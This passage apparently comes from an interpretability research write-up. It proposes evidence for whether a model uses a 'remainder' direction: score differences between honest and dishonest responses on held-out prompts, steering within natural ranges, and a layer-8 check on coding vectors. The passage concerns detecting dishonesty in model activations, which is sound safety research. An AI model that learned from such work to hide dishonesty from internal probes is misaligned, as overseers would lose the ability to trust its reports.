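Claiming that the model itself uses the remainder requires evidence from unaltered activations. The remainder's score should differ between honest and dishonest responses on held-out prompts, and steering should work at strengths that keep this score within its natural range. The same check would help resolve the puzzle of the coding vectors by showing whether the model's activations at layer 8 ever score highly on any of the 800 when it writes code without steering.
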